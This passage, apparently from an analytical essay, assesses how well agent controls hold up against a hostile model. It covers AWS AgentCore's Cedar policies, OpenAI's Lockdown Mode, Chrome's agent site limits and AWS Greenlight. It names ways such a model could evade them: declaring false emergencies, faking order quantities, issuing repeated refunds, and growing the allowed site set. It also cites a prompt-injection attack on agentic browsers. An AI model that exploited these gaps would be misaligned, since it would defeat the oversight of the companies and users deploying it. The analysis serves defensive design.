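Strict rules also need an exception for emergencies. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules in hospitals, which let an emergency doctor open the file of a patient she doesn't normally treat. If a burst pipe costs 6,000 euros to repair, the purchasing company needs a way to pay at once. It is probably safest for a manager to make the payment manually from a different account. If the agent could declare emergencies itself, a hostile model could bypass the rules by declaring false ones.

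A rule can cost more than it saves. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a year and a clerk's approval costs 5 euros per payment, for a total of 5,000 euros a year. Without a cap, a successful attack can cost 50,000 euros, so approvals pay for themselves if they stop one such attack every ten years. With a cap, an attack discovered the same day costs at most 2,000 euros, and approvals would have to stop at least five attacks every two years. The company could then reasonably drop them for ordinary invoices. Gong makes a similar point about finance, where the gains from automation have to exceed the cost of making it trustworthy. This arithmetic is a poor guide when other people bear the loss, as customers do when their records leak.

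### AgentCore's policy engine

Several companies now sell controls that a designer can assess with the same questions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a monitor for agents in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools compares every request with rules written in Cedar, and refuses any request that no rule permits. AWS advises treating the model as an untrusted actor in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Because the check runs outside the model, a hostile model can't change the verdict on a given request, but it can still look for requests that the rules permit.

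One of AWS's example rules allows a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The status comes from the customer's login token, which the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. A hostile model can write "50" whatever the customer ordered, so the rule works only if the discount tool independently looks up the order.

The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always refuse. Hiding them adds no protection against a hostile model, because the test assumes an adversary who knows every tool, so the company has to rely on the refusal. AWS presents hiding as an extra protection, since a model can't request a tool it doesn't know about.

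Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, so the refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits the size of each refund but not the number, and a hostile model could issue a hundred of them. The rule is described as allowing refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. It would also accept a negative amount unless the refund tool rejects it. These are small errors, but their presence in AWS's own teaching example shows how easily a policy's author can miss something. For payments that agents make through AgentCore, EconoTimes reports that AWS has added separate budget and time controls.

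AWS also helps policy authors with an analysis tool that can compare two versions of a policy and report whether the new one allows more. In AWS's example, an author adds a condition to the exception that blocks discounts on limited editions. The condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old policy blocked now gets the discount, even though the change looks stricter.

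According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the operator can set the whole engine to record its decisions without enforcing them, so that no rule can block anything. This is sensible for testing new rules on real traffic, but the lender could not rely on an engine that the company can put into this mode. A rule's status is also easy to misread, because AWS's sample output lists a rule that only records its decisions as "ACTIVE" and uses a separate field to show that it isn't enforcing anything.

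In AWS's example, a rule under test blocks a message if a classifier scores it above 0.7 for violent content. This rule fails the hostile-model test because it depends on a second model. It doesn't weaken the other rules, because in Cedar a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. A company should still keep a list of the rules that depend on a score, so that nobody treats them as firm limits.

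### Lockdown Mode and Chrome's site limits

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a blunter method. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that turns off features an attacker could use to extract data. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also can't show images in its answers, which an attacker had used to leak conversations from ChatGPT's macOS app.

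For browsing, this passes the hostile-model test because no message reaches the attacker's server, whatever address the model writes, provided OpenAI's software works as described. A stored page can still contain an injection that makes the answer wrong. Workspace administrators can also keep selected apps and actions available, and any that can send data could leak it. Users have to trust OpenAI to apply the restrictions, because the announcement describes no way to verify them from outside.

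Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less capable by removing or limiting features such as live web access, file downloads and Agent Mode. OpenAI says most users don't need it. It would suit a finance director who discusses confidential accounts with ChatGPT, but the purchasing agent couldn't do its job under such restrictions.

Agents that operate a web browser need live access, and they put at risk the same-origin policy, the rule that normally stops one website from reading another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to get around this rule and steal content from other sites or forge the user's actions there. The paper demonstrates a complete attack on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

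Google limits which sites Chrome's agent may use in each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the agent can read some sites but can click and type only on a smaller set. The first version tracked only the smaller set. Ordinary browser code enforces the limits it tracks, so a deceived model can't act on a site outside the smaller set.

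But a model decides which sites belong in the set. When the planning model proposes a new site, a second model, the critic, judges whether it is relevant to the task. The critic sees a description of the proposed action but no raw web content, so a malicious page can't reach it directly. This helps if an outsider has deceived the planning model. But if both models may output anything, the set can grow to include any site, so the limit fails the test. Google built the critic on Gemini, which also does the planning, so the two models may share weaknesses.

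Some of Chrome's other checks don't depend on a model. The user has to confirm before the agent visits a bank or medical site on a fixed list, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. By contrast, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase. The purchasing company could get a firmer guarantee by giving the browser a fixed list of its 40 suppliers' websites. Google can't do this for a general assistant, because it doesn't know in advance where a user will want to go.

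### The promise of mathematical certainty

In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for an agent and uses automated reasoning to check the agent's actions against them. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman's argument for it: an agent that errs in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The figure is closer to 37 percent, and the argument is sound if errors are independent and each one matters.

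Customers write their rules for Greenlight in ordinary language, and automated reasoning can't establish that the formal version expresses what they meant. Garman's further claim that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" therefore goes too far.

Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past behavior. This can capture habits that nobody wrote down, but it gives the model some influence over its own limits. If the purchasing agent has been paying invoices without delivery records for months, a rule drawn from its history might permit that. A person should approve every inferred permission before the monitor enforces it.
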